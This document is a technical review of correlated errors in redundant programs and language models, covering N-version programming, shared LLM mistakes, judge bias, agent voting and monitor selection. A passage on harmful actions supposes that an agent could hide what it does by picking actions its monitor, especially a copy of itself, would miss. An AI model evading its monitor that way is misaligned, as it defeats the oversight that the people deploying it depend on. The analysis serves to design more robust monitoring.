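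Joseph objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make similar errors, since programs with different wrong answers would not outvote a correct one. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which can't produce an answer has failed too. Whether it has depends on the application. The Gothenburg railway, for example, could safely turn its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. But the objection makes little difference to the experiment, because the researchers got the same results when they held a separate vote on each of the 241 answers.

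The critics also pointed to a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams wrote programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the study had counted faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, which can happen even when the faults differ. They also thought the study's 64-page specification, compared with six pages for their own, had dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

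A larger study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, supported them. A NASA-led team that included Kelly tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

It is harder to dismiss the criticisms that the programs were small, averaging 554 lines, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications. They did find that the failures of a program by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none, but one case cannot show how professional teams would do.

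### What voting still gained

Voting can still help when programs do not fail independently. Based on the counts of joint failures, an average group of three programs would have failed on about 37 of the million inputs, 19 times fewer than the 702 for the average program. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about one. In the NASA study, the average failure rate fell from 0.6% for one program to 0.02% for three.

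Littlewood and colleagues report that every controlled experiment they knew of found a gain on average. Individual groups varied widely, and some groups of three in the 1986 data did worse than some single programs. Six of the programs never failed, so no vote could have improved on them. But a buyer could not have known in advance which six, and voting protects against picking an unusually bad program.

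The extra programs also cost money that could have paid for better testing of one. An engineer cannot calculate a pair's reliability by multiplying the two failure rates, because the programs may not fail independently. If each program fails once in 1,000 inputs, multiplying gives one joint failure in a million, but it takes about 4.6 million tests without a joint failure to show with 99% confidence that the rate is no higher. Life-critical software may need to be far more reliable than that, and Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for such software.

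Coding agents have made extra versions much cheaper to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced programs that passed 200 acceptance tests. These programs were then run on a million inputs, and 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 that would be expected if the programs failed independently. The other 21 programs form 210 possible pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs combined programs from different agent systems.

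The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the first circle can be far larger than the second. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle check seems hard rather than ambiguous, and writing the program in another language did not make the geometry easier.

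Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed on 173. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the worst group failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as the 429 on which any two programs failed together.

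## How often different language models make the same mistake

Many of the programs that Ron and colleagues collected failed on the same inputs, even though different agent systems had written them. Shared mistakes are a concern on every kind of task when a company uses one language model to check another. Models in the same family, which one developer builds from related designs and training data, may miss the same problems. The usual advice is therefore to choose a monitor from a different family than the agent's.

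Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, which Reid and O'Callaghan co-wrote, gives a cautious version of this advice. It recommends using judges (language models that assess other models' work) with "meaningfully different training lineages". Otherwise the system may be a monoculture, in which the models share so many flaws that their agreement proves little. It also warns that buying from a different provider may not be enough.

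### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they give the same answer, but accurate models agree often even when their mistakes are unrelated. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree at least that often. If they are each right half the time instead, both are right on 25% of questions, and they agree much less often overall.

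In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also used answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guesses among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

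A monitor can work out its own answer and raise an alarm if the agent's answer differs. At Helm's rate, it would raise no alarm on 60% of the questions that both it and the agent got wrong, because their answers would match.

Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose the three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of the models that get a question wrong. Two such models choosing independently would pick the same option 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. Much of the 60% could therefore come from the questions rather than from any connection between the models, although a monitor that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will miss the error in either case.

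Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that uses all the answers but corrects for accuracy. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

**CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Observed agreement is based on the probability each model gives each option, so two models that split their probability between the same two options count as partly agreeing even if their first choices differ.

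For example, suppose that questions have four options and models are always certain of their answers. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 65.3% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is 0.31. Two models that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.3% by chance, and if they actually agree on 93%, their CAPA is 0.28. The second pair agrees much more often but is slightly less similar by this measure.

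### Developer, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors, to find which pairs of models most often chose the same wrong answers. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Change on Hugging Face | Change on Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not measured |
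| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, high accuracy raised agreement about six times as much as a shared developer did. On Hugging Face, developer and architecture mattered more. The regressions explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again made more similar errors, while the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

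Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and it also seemed to hold for models with a quite different architecture.

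This trend is a problem for oversight, because companies want accurate models both as agents and as monitors. However, mistakes in the answer key could produce some of the trend, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a different task, in which small models made rough numerical estimates. It flagged 5.5% of the items as possibly having wrong answers, but removing them changed the models' average error on each item by only about 5%.

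### Judges that favour models like themselves

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

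One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of the answers from a larger model in Meta's Llama family. In multiple choice, however, the Llama model had scored higher, with 51% to the Qwen model's 41%. The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the marks that judge gave it averaged 0.84 across all the judges. Models more similar to a judge also tended to be more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for each judge. The four largest judges had the weakest correlations, between 0.35 and 0.45.

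Excluding models related to the agent is therefore not enough to remove this bias, because a model from another developer can also be similar to it. According to Kim and colleagues, the bias arises because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. In their tests, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A monitor weaker than the agent may therefore flag correct work as wrong.

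These judges could rely only on their own knowledge. A monitor that can run the agent's code or look up the customer's account depends less on what it would have answered itself. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that checking a solution is sometimes easier than producing one, but they did not test whether the bias is smaller in those cases.

### Learning from a different model

Differences between models also help when one trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels examples and a larger one is trained on those labels. A company could train a monitor this way if it had too few labels from people. The larger model can end up better than the small one because it already has correct information about some things that the small one gets wrong.

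Goel and colleagues ran this training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' average of 79.2%. The larger models gained more on tasks where they were less like their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

The researchers also trained the larger models on correct labels, to see how much they could learn without a teacher's knowledge. The models trained by the teacher correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right and these versions got wrong. They had apparently learned something from the teacher that the other versions did not learn from correct labels alone. But all of the models were small, with at most nine billion weights, and nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another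 without also changing its abilities. The experiment therefore can't prove that the difference between models causes the gain.

### When every model fails

A company cannot use a pairwise measure alone to work out how often three or more monitors will all fail. Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions, and the error correlation ρ between every two of them is 0.3. Any two then both miss 1.675% of harmful actions. With these same correlations, all three might miss the same 1.675%, in which case the third monitor catches nothing that the first two both miss, or there might be no action that all three miss.

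In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) counted these complete failures directly, using up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Questions | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (67 models) | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (52 models) | 130 | 0 |

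Picking a model for each question or taking a vote could not have prevented the 17 failures in mathematics, because no model answered those questions correctly. Chen also used the correlations between pairs of models to estimate how often all of them would fail together. A standard statistical model predicted 2.1%, but the real rate was about 2.5 times as high. The prediction was exact for two models and got worse as more were added. The formula for two monitors therefore still holds, but a company should not use it to estimate how often five or ten monitors will fail together.

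The question format also made a large difference. Chen re-asked 79 of the science questions without the answer options. All the models got the same ten wrong (12.7%), though at least one model had answered each correctly in multiple choice. With 52 models and four options, at least one will nearly always guess correctly, which makes questions that every model gets wrong look rarer than they are. Agents' work seldom comes with a list of options, so the free-answer results are probably the better guide.

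All the counts are small, so a few wrong answer keys would change them noticeably. Grading can also introduce errors. Chen had to mark everything again after finding that an earlier grading program had misread the answers of wordy models.

### Predicting shared failures from ordinary answers

A company choosing a monitor may have no graded questions that resemble its own work. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to use models' ordinary writing to predict which ones fail together. They collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 38 models, using 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well a program could compress two models' answers together.

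Compression works by exploiting patterns. If two answers follow similar patterns, the program needs little extra space for the second once it has processed the first. With C for compressed length and xy for one text followed by the other, the distance between texts x and y is:

**distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)**

If two texts compress to 600 bytes each and 1,000 bytes together, the distance between them is 400/600, or 0.67. The distance also depends on how often each character occurs, which reveals little about how a model works. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled each answer, measured the distances again and removed the part that the shuffled texts could explain, leaving the part that reflected the order of the text.

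They then gave the same 38 models questions from ten benchmarks and counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer. To account for wrong options that many models choose, they compared each pair's wrong answers with those of the other 36 models. Their score for shared failure is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce, and its maximum is 1. It averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the pairs with the most different writing.

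The association was in the expected direction on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. But the average rank correlation was only −0.216, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in ranks, and on six benchmarks the result, taken alone, could have been chance. The method might help a company draw up a shortlist, but it can't reliably predict whether a particular pair will fail together.

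The result also depends on the shuffling step. Without it, models whose writing differed more had slightly more failures in common. Tieman and Markou give a reason for the correction, but since the correction reverses the conclusion, it is worth waiting for other researchers to repeat the work. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models this way makes a group of them more reliable.

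### Why counting providers overstates diversity

Tieman and Markou warn that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a system is. They take this point from the work of Kim, Goel and their colleagues and did not measure it themselves, but Chen's correlations show how large the overstatement can be. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers reduces the noise only as much as this number of independent models would:

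**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

On a hard set of multiple-choice questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.38 between models from different families. With that correlation, nine models from nine providers are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and a hundred would be equivalent to less than 2.7.

Models from different providers can also behave almost identically. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two. A company that bought both to check one against the other would rarely have seen them disagree.

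Kim and colleagues simulated what such a monoculture could do to job applicants. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants were rejected by every firm, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been independent. Some of those rejected may have been unsuitable, but the firms' use of different models gave the others much less of a second chance than one might expect.

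### Tests beyond exam questions

Most of these results come from questions with one correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Although the three models come from different companies, asking all of them was only slightly more informative than asking one.

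Part of this correlation may come from events that nobody could have predicted. Two forecasters who put every event at 50% would make identical errors even if they had nothing else in common. The figures are therefore not comparable with the ρ of two monitors that each either catch or miss an action.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) uses a task closer to the work of agents. Its models played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must work out what their teammates know. Copies of one model misread a teammate together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. When copies of Claude Opus watched the same game, they all misread a teammate in 9.0% of cases. Four different Claude models all did so in 7.5% of cases, although they were individually less accurate.

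### Another family, or just another model?

The Hanabi result shows that a company can gain something by switching to another model in the same family. Other evidence suggests that most of the gain comes from this switch. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found a correlation of about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

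Chen found that the correlation was only slightly higher within model families than between them. On the easier questions, it was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On the harder questions, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 between families, while two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.80.

These figures can be used to weigh a different family against a weaker monitor. Suppose an agent decides whether to approve refunds and gets 5% of its decisions wrong. The monitor makes each decision again and raises an alarm if it disagrees. There are only two possible answers, so when both models are wrong they agree and the error goes through. If the agent's error rate is *p* and the monitor's is *q*, the earlier formula for two monitors becomes:

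**P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))**

The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, with Chen's correlations for the harder questions.

| Monitor | Monitor's error rate | ρ | Errors that get through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | 5% | 0.80 | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| Another model from the same family | 5% | 0.40 | 21.6 | 28.4 |
| A model from another family | 5% | 0.38 | 20.6 | 29.4 |
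| A weaker model from another family | 10% | 0.38 | 29.8 | 70.2 |

Checking an agent's decisions with any other equally accurate model, instead of the agent's own, nearly halves the errors that get through. Choosing a model from another family stops only one more error per 1,000 decisions. This advantage disappears if the model from the other family has an error rate above about 5.5% instead of 5%. The limit is about 6.3% with the correlations for the easier questions. So a company that already has a good second model from the same family should switch to one from another family only if it is almost as accurate.

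If the only alternative is a second copy of the agent's model, though, a model from another family could be wrong on almost 18% of decisions and still let no more errors through than the copy. But it would raise far more false alarms. Even one as accurate as the copy raises about 20 more, which would take a reviewer an extra 80 minutes at four minutes each.

Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation also suggests that accuracy can matter more than diversity. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest model from each company, even though these models ranked applicants more similarly than randomly chosen models did. Similarly, Chen found that a majority vote among three models of unequal quality was on average less accurate than the best of the three.

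Giving the agent and the monitor different models does not help if both rely on the same faulty information. In a simulation by He and Yu, three reviewers voted on a change that their shared source wrongly supported. The majority approved it 97.3% of the time when the reviewers had the same model label and 96.8% when their labels differed. Giving the reviewers separate sources reduced this to 6.7%. It also made them disagree in 91% of cases instead of 26%, which would have warned an operator that something was wrong. He and Yu programmed the reviewers' behaviour, so these figures follow from their assumptions and do not measure real models.

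Using a second developer can also protect against an outage or a faulty update at the first. Correlations between answers don't measure either risk.

### Wrong answers and harmful actions

These studies looked at wrong answers in exams, mathematics, programming, forecasts, job applications and a card game. None measured how often models from different families miss the same harmful action by an agent. The table on refunds therefore uses correlations from exam questions, and the real correlations for missed harmful actions could be higher or lower.

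An agent can carry out a task correctly and still do harm because nobody authorised it, so findings about shared wrong answers may not apply to harmful actions. For example, most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about what the user had agreed to. How often two models miss the same physics question is weak evidence of whether they would both misjudge what a user had agreed to.

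An agent might also try to hide what it is doing by choosing actions that its monitor is likely to miss. It could probably predict what a copy of itself would miss better than what an unfamiliar model would. This is a stronger argument than the benchmark results for using a monitor from another model family, but it too needs testing on harmful actions.

A company can run such a test itself by collecting harmful actions that its own agents took in trials and counting how many each candidate monitor misses. If the rates were the same as in the refund example, a copy of the agent's model would miss 81% of them, another model from the same family 43%, and an equally good model from another family 41%. About 25 actions per monitor would usually be enough to distinguish the copy from the other two models, but distinguishing those two from each other would take nearly 9,000 per monitor.

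## Voting and checking among agents that share a model

A company can give the same step to several agents and accept the majority answer instead of adding a monitor. This is N-version programming with language models in place of programmers. A small model costs little to run five times, and disagreements between the agents show which steps a person should check. The vote and the disagreements are both less useful when the agents make the same mistakes.

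### The Six Sigma Agent

The Six Sigma manufacturing standard allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) aim for that rate with language models because errors accumulate over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job without error only 37% of the time.

In this design, a planner splits the job into the smallest steps that have a definite right answer. Five agents then work on each step at the same time, using small models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash). A program groups answers with the same meaning, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as votes for the same answer. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise, the system adds agents four at a time, up to 13. Later steps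 treat the winning answer as a verified fact, so a wrong majority can cause errors in those steps too.

In one example, agents checked an invoice for $47,832.15 against a contract. They all agreed on the first six steps. In the seventh, one agent added up a column wrongly and the others outvoted it. The system found an overcharge of $234.18.

Patel and colleagues report that a single small model makes 50,000 errors per million steps, that five votes cut this to 1,100, and that adding agents when the vote is close cuts it to 3.4. They also report 80% lower costs than with expensive reasoning models. Running five agents takes 47% longer than running one, because the system has to wait for the slowest.

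The error rates seem to be calculations, not measurements. An appendix derives them from the binomial formula, which gives the chance that a majority of *n* agents are wrong if each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors are independent:

**P_ind = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), over every k that is a majority of n**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from *n*. With *p* at 5%, five agents give 1,158 errors per million, close to the reported figure. Thirteen agents give about 1.03 per million, not 3.4. The paper doesn't report how many steps the researchers tested. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 steps without an error.

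The way the system adds agents is also a problem. Under the 60% rule, three votes out of five are enough to accept an answer, but in the paper's examples a 3–2 split brings in more agents. Even if every 3–2 split did so and errors were independent, at least four of the first five agents would be wrong on 30 steps per million. If they gave the same wrong answer, the system would accept it without asking for more votes, and the error rate would already be nine times the target.

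### How much correlation a vote can tolerate

Patel and colleagues justify independence by pointing out that each agent runs with its own random seed, which varies how it words and reasons through an answer. But a new seed does not change what the model has learned. They therefore also consider correlated errors, by assuming that on a share ρ of steps the agents are all right or all wrong together, and that on the rest they err independently. Nuclear engineers make a similar split with what they call a beta factor. The error rate of the vote is then:

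**P = ρp + (1 − ρ)P_ind**

Under this assumption, the error correlation between any two agents is exactly ρ. To find the largest ρ that still meets a target *T*, set *P* equal to *T* and solve:

**ρ = (T − P_ind) / (p − P_ind)**

The paper instead gives (p − T) / (p − P_ind), which is 1 minus the correct answer. From this, Patel and colleagues conclude that 11 agents with a 5% error rate could tolerate a correlation ρ of about 0.99. But 11 agents would make 5.8 errors per million even if their errors were independent, so they can't meet the target at any positive ρ. The paper's list of team sizes shows that 13 are needed.

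With 13 agents, the largest tolerable ρ is (0.0000034 − 0.00000103) / 0.05, or about 0.00005. This means that at most about one in 21,000 of an agent's errors can be one that all the others make too.

Patel and colleagues' own estimates of ρ are far above that limit: 0.42 for copies of one model, 0.18 when the copies run with more randomness, and 0.08 for models from different families. The table shows the results of their formula for these values when each agent is wrong 5% of the time.

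| Error correlation (ρ) | Errors per million, five agents | Errors per million, 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,158 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1,646 | 501 |
| 0.08 (different families) | 5,065 | 4,001 |
| 0.18 (one model, more randomness) | 9,950 | 9,001 |
| 0.42 (copies of one model) | 21,672 | 21,001 |

Even the most diverse group of 13 would make more than 1,000 times as many errors as the target allows. Voting is still useful, since five agents from different families would make about a tenth as many errors as one agent, but most of the gain comes from the first few agents. The correlation could also be higher than 0.08. Chen found a correlation of 0.38 between families on hard exam questions, and at that level 13 agents would make about 19,000 errors per million.

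The majority's error rate can also exceed the formula's value, which Patel and colleagues present as an upper limit. Suppose three agents are each wrong on 5% of steps, with a correlation of 0.3 between the errors of each pair. The formula gives an error rate of 2.0% for their majority vote. If the three are never all wrong on the same step, and each pair is wrong together on 1.675% of steps, the correlations are still 0.3. But the majority is then wrong on 3 × 1.675%, or about 5.0%, of steps, so the vote is no better than a single agent.

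### Certifying a chain without assuming independence

Correlated failures are a disadvantage only when one agent is supposed to back up another. They improve reliability when agents work in a chain, where every agent has to succeed. Suppose two agents in a chain each fail on 5% of jobs. If their failures are independent, both succeed on 90.3% of jobs. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 91.7%, because more of the failures happen on the same jobs.

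Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often language models fail on the same tasks. In their main experiment, one agent passed its work to another on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, and ordinary code checked whether each agent followed rules such as refund policies and transaction limits. When both agents ran on the same small model from the AI company Mistral, one failed on 39.4% of tasks and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, whereas independent failures would have coincided on 14.6%. On 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both did.

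Some of these joint failures may be cascades, in which one agent's error spreads to another. But copies of the model that never saw each other's work failed together nearly as often, with both failing on about 84% of the tasks where at least one did.

To certify a chain, a company needs a success rate that it can be confident the chain exceeds. Multiplying the agents' success rates assumes independence. Without any assumption about how failures coincide, all that the individual rates establish is:

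**1 − sum of the failure rates ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ success rate of the weakest agent**

For four agents that each fail 5% of the time, the lower limit on the chance that all four succeed is 80%, slightly below the 81.5% that independence would give. A company with a short chain of reliable agents can therefore add up their failure rates and ignore correlation. But if each of the four fails 40% of the time, the sum is 160%, and the formula gives no useful lower limit.

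Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better limit by also measuring how often pairs and triples of agents succeed on the same tasks. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and the measured rates constrain the probabilities of these patterns. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best or worst case under constraints, then gives the lowest chance that all four succeed. Because the measured rates come from a sample, the calculation allows each one to vary within a margin of error.

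They tried this on 717 tasks that four copies of one model had all attempted. All four succeeded on 53.3%.

| What the company measured | Success rate it can certify with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Single agents and pairs | 24.6% |
| Single agents, pairs and triples | 41.2% |
| All four agents on every task | About 50% |

The last row requires only a count of the tasks on which all four succeeded and an allowance for chance, with no linear program. It is also the best result, so a company that can run the whole chain many times should do that. The linear program is useful when groups of agents have worked on the same tasks but the complete chain has not.

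Most of what the company loses with the linear program comes from the limited sample size. If it knew the rates for single agents and pairs exactly, it could certify 50.8% instead of 24.6%. The margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving that loss would take roughly four times as many tasks. The number of patterns also doubles with each added agent, so a chain of fifty agents is too large for the method. The certificate holds only for the models, tasks and arrangement that the company tested, so a model upgrade invalidates it.

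Fitting a standard statistical model of the correlations and calculating the success rate from it can give the wrong answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose individual and pairwise success rates matched such a model exactly, but which all succeeded together less often than it predicted. A limit that was supposed to be valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data increased confidence in the wrong number.

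They also offer a test for companies that watch results as they come in and stop when they look good. Suppose a company wants to show that a chain succeeds more than 80% of the time. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after every success and halves it after every failure. If the chain's true chance of success is 80% or lower on each task, whatever happened on earlier ones, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The company can certify the chain as soon as the score reaches 20. That takes 26 tasks if the chain succeeds on all of them, and typically about 80 if its true success rate is 90%. The test uses only whether the whole chain succeeded, so correlation between the agents doesn't affect it.

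### Why correlation coefficients shift with failure rates

A company that compares candidate monitors by how strongly their errors correlate with those of its existing monitor can be misled if the candidates fail at different rates. Suppose the existing monitor misses 5% of harmful actions, and a candidate misses 20%, including all those the existing monitor misses. Adding the candidate would catch no additional harmful actions. Yet the correlation is only 0.46, because the candidate also misses many actions that the existing monitor catches.

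Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into this problem in their own results. They replaced the second agent in the chain with a weaker Mistral model, then with a Google model. The correlation with the first agent was 0.75 for the Mistral model and 0.82 for Google's. The Mistral model failed on 51% of tasks, often when the first agent had succeeded, and these extra failures lowered its correlation. The difference is therefore not good evidence that buying from another company made shared failures more common.

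The researchers therefore prefer the odds ratio, which is the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. It was about 784 for two copies of the same model, 131 for the two Mistral models and 107 for the pair from different companies. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. These results fit other evidence that changing the model matters more than changing the vendor. However, the researchers acknowledge that they had planned to use another measure and chose the odds ratio after seeing the data.

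A company can't tell from the odds ratio how many failures it will have. In a smaller test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the ratio was higher than for any other pair, but the two agents failed together on only 33 of 1,901 tasks. The most useful figure for choosing a monitor is the share of the existing monitor's misses that the candidate catches.

### What agreement is worth

Many systems send a case to a person only when agents disagree. McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harnessing Disagreement* with three agents, none of which is a language model. Two of them sort network traffic by how dangerous it looks. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, and the other compares each record with the five most similar past records. The third agent compares their answers and decides what to do with them.

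On 82,332 test records, the two classifiers were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. Both were wrong on 13.4% of records, 3.53 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They work quite differently, but they learned from the same data and used the same features of each record. The classifiers agreed on 57.2% of the records that the system got wrong, so a rule that escalates only disagreements to a person would have missed those errors.

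The published counts imply that when the two classifiers agreed, they were wrong 13.7% of the time, compared with about 19.5% for either one alone. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been at most 5.5%. Agreement should therefore make an operator only a little more confident.

McDonnell and colleagues also report that 90.6% of dangerous errors, in which the system rated a record as less severe than it was, occurred when the classifiers agreed. This share is high largely because the system chose the more severe rating when the classifiers disagreed. That rule eliminated most of the dangerous errors in those cases but could not change ratings on which the classifiers agreed. Before the rule was applied, only about 41% of the dangerous errors had occurred under agreement.

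To catch some of these errors, the system also sends a record to a person when both classifiers label it normal without high confidence. This adds 5,590 reviews and would catch about 400 dangerous errors if the reviewers were always right, or about one in every 14 reviews. Among all cases where the classifiers agreed, only about one in 44 contained a dangerous error, so random checks of those cases would find fewer errors per review.

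Making one classifier stronger can make disagreement a weaker warning of errors. When McDonnell and colleagues enlarged the random forest, its accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points, but disagreements fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records and dangerous errors rose from 1.83% to 2.18%. They had also changed the features it used, so the forest's size may not be the only cause. On a set of hospital records, the same measures moved in the same direction, but only slightly.

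Replacing the second classifier with a third method gave mixed results. On network traffic, it lowered the error correlation from 0.61 to 0.52 and reduced dangerous errors. On the hospital records, it raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.70 and increased dangerous errors by 3.1 percentage points. A company can't tell from two methods' descriptions whether they will fail differently from each other, so it has to test each pair on its own data.

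### When agents discuss their answers

Agents that disagree could also try to resolve it by talking. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran teams of agents on 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, financial calculations and programming. In most of the non-programming tasks, the agents first answered alone. They then read one another's answers, reasons and stated confidence, and could revise their answers over up to four more rounds. The researchers analysed 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

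Language models labelled what went wrong in the discussions, and a sample of the labels was checked against human judgements. In 94.9% of the failed discussions, the agents had failed to correct an error, and in 83.4% they had reached a decision badly, for example by agreeing too early. A discussion that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct an error, so these figures are more informative when compared with those for 500 successful discussions. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents had agreed too early in 71% of failures and 20% of successes. The labelling model's input identified the failed discussions as failures, which may have widened the gap.

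The way majorities changed is firmer evidence, because it depends only on the answers.

| Majority before discussion | Share of runs | What discussion did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 61% | Corrected about a third |
| Right | 39% | Spoiled about a tenth |

Discussion therefore helped on balance. Much of the gain came from medical questions, for which the agents could search textbooks. Discussion made the results worse on ethical questions, where it led a correct majority to a wrong answer in 12% of runs and corrected a wrong majority in only 3%. Across all subjects, a correct minority changed the final answer in 6% of runs and failed to in 14%.

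Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on questions that required combining several facts, but increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often ignored a correct minority. Pitre and colleagues also found that agents became more confident as the discussion went on, even when they were wrong, so stated confidence is a poor way to decide which agent to believe.

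They suggest that agents on the same model share blind spots that go unchallenged in discussion. This is plausible, but their experiment can't show it, because the single-model and multi-model teams answered different questions.

### Another agent, an outside test or a person

An outside test checks an answer against something other than a model's opinion. For example, a program can compare a refund with the order record. Suppose such a test catches 60% of wrong answers, including those that all the agents share. The table uses Patel and colleagues' formula and their two estimates of ρ to show how many errors would remain in 1,000 steps.

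| Arrangement | Models from different families (ρ = 0.08) | Copies of one model (ρ = 0.42) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50 | 50 |
| Five agents vote | 5.1 | 21.7 |
| Thirteen agents vote | 4.0 | 21.0 |
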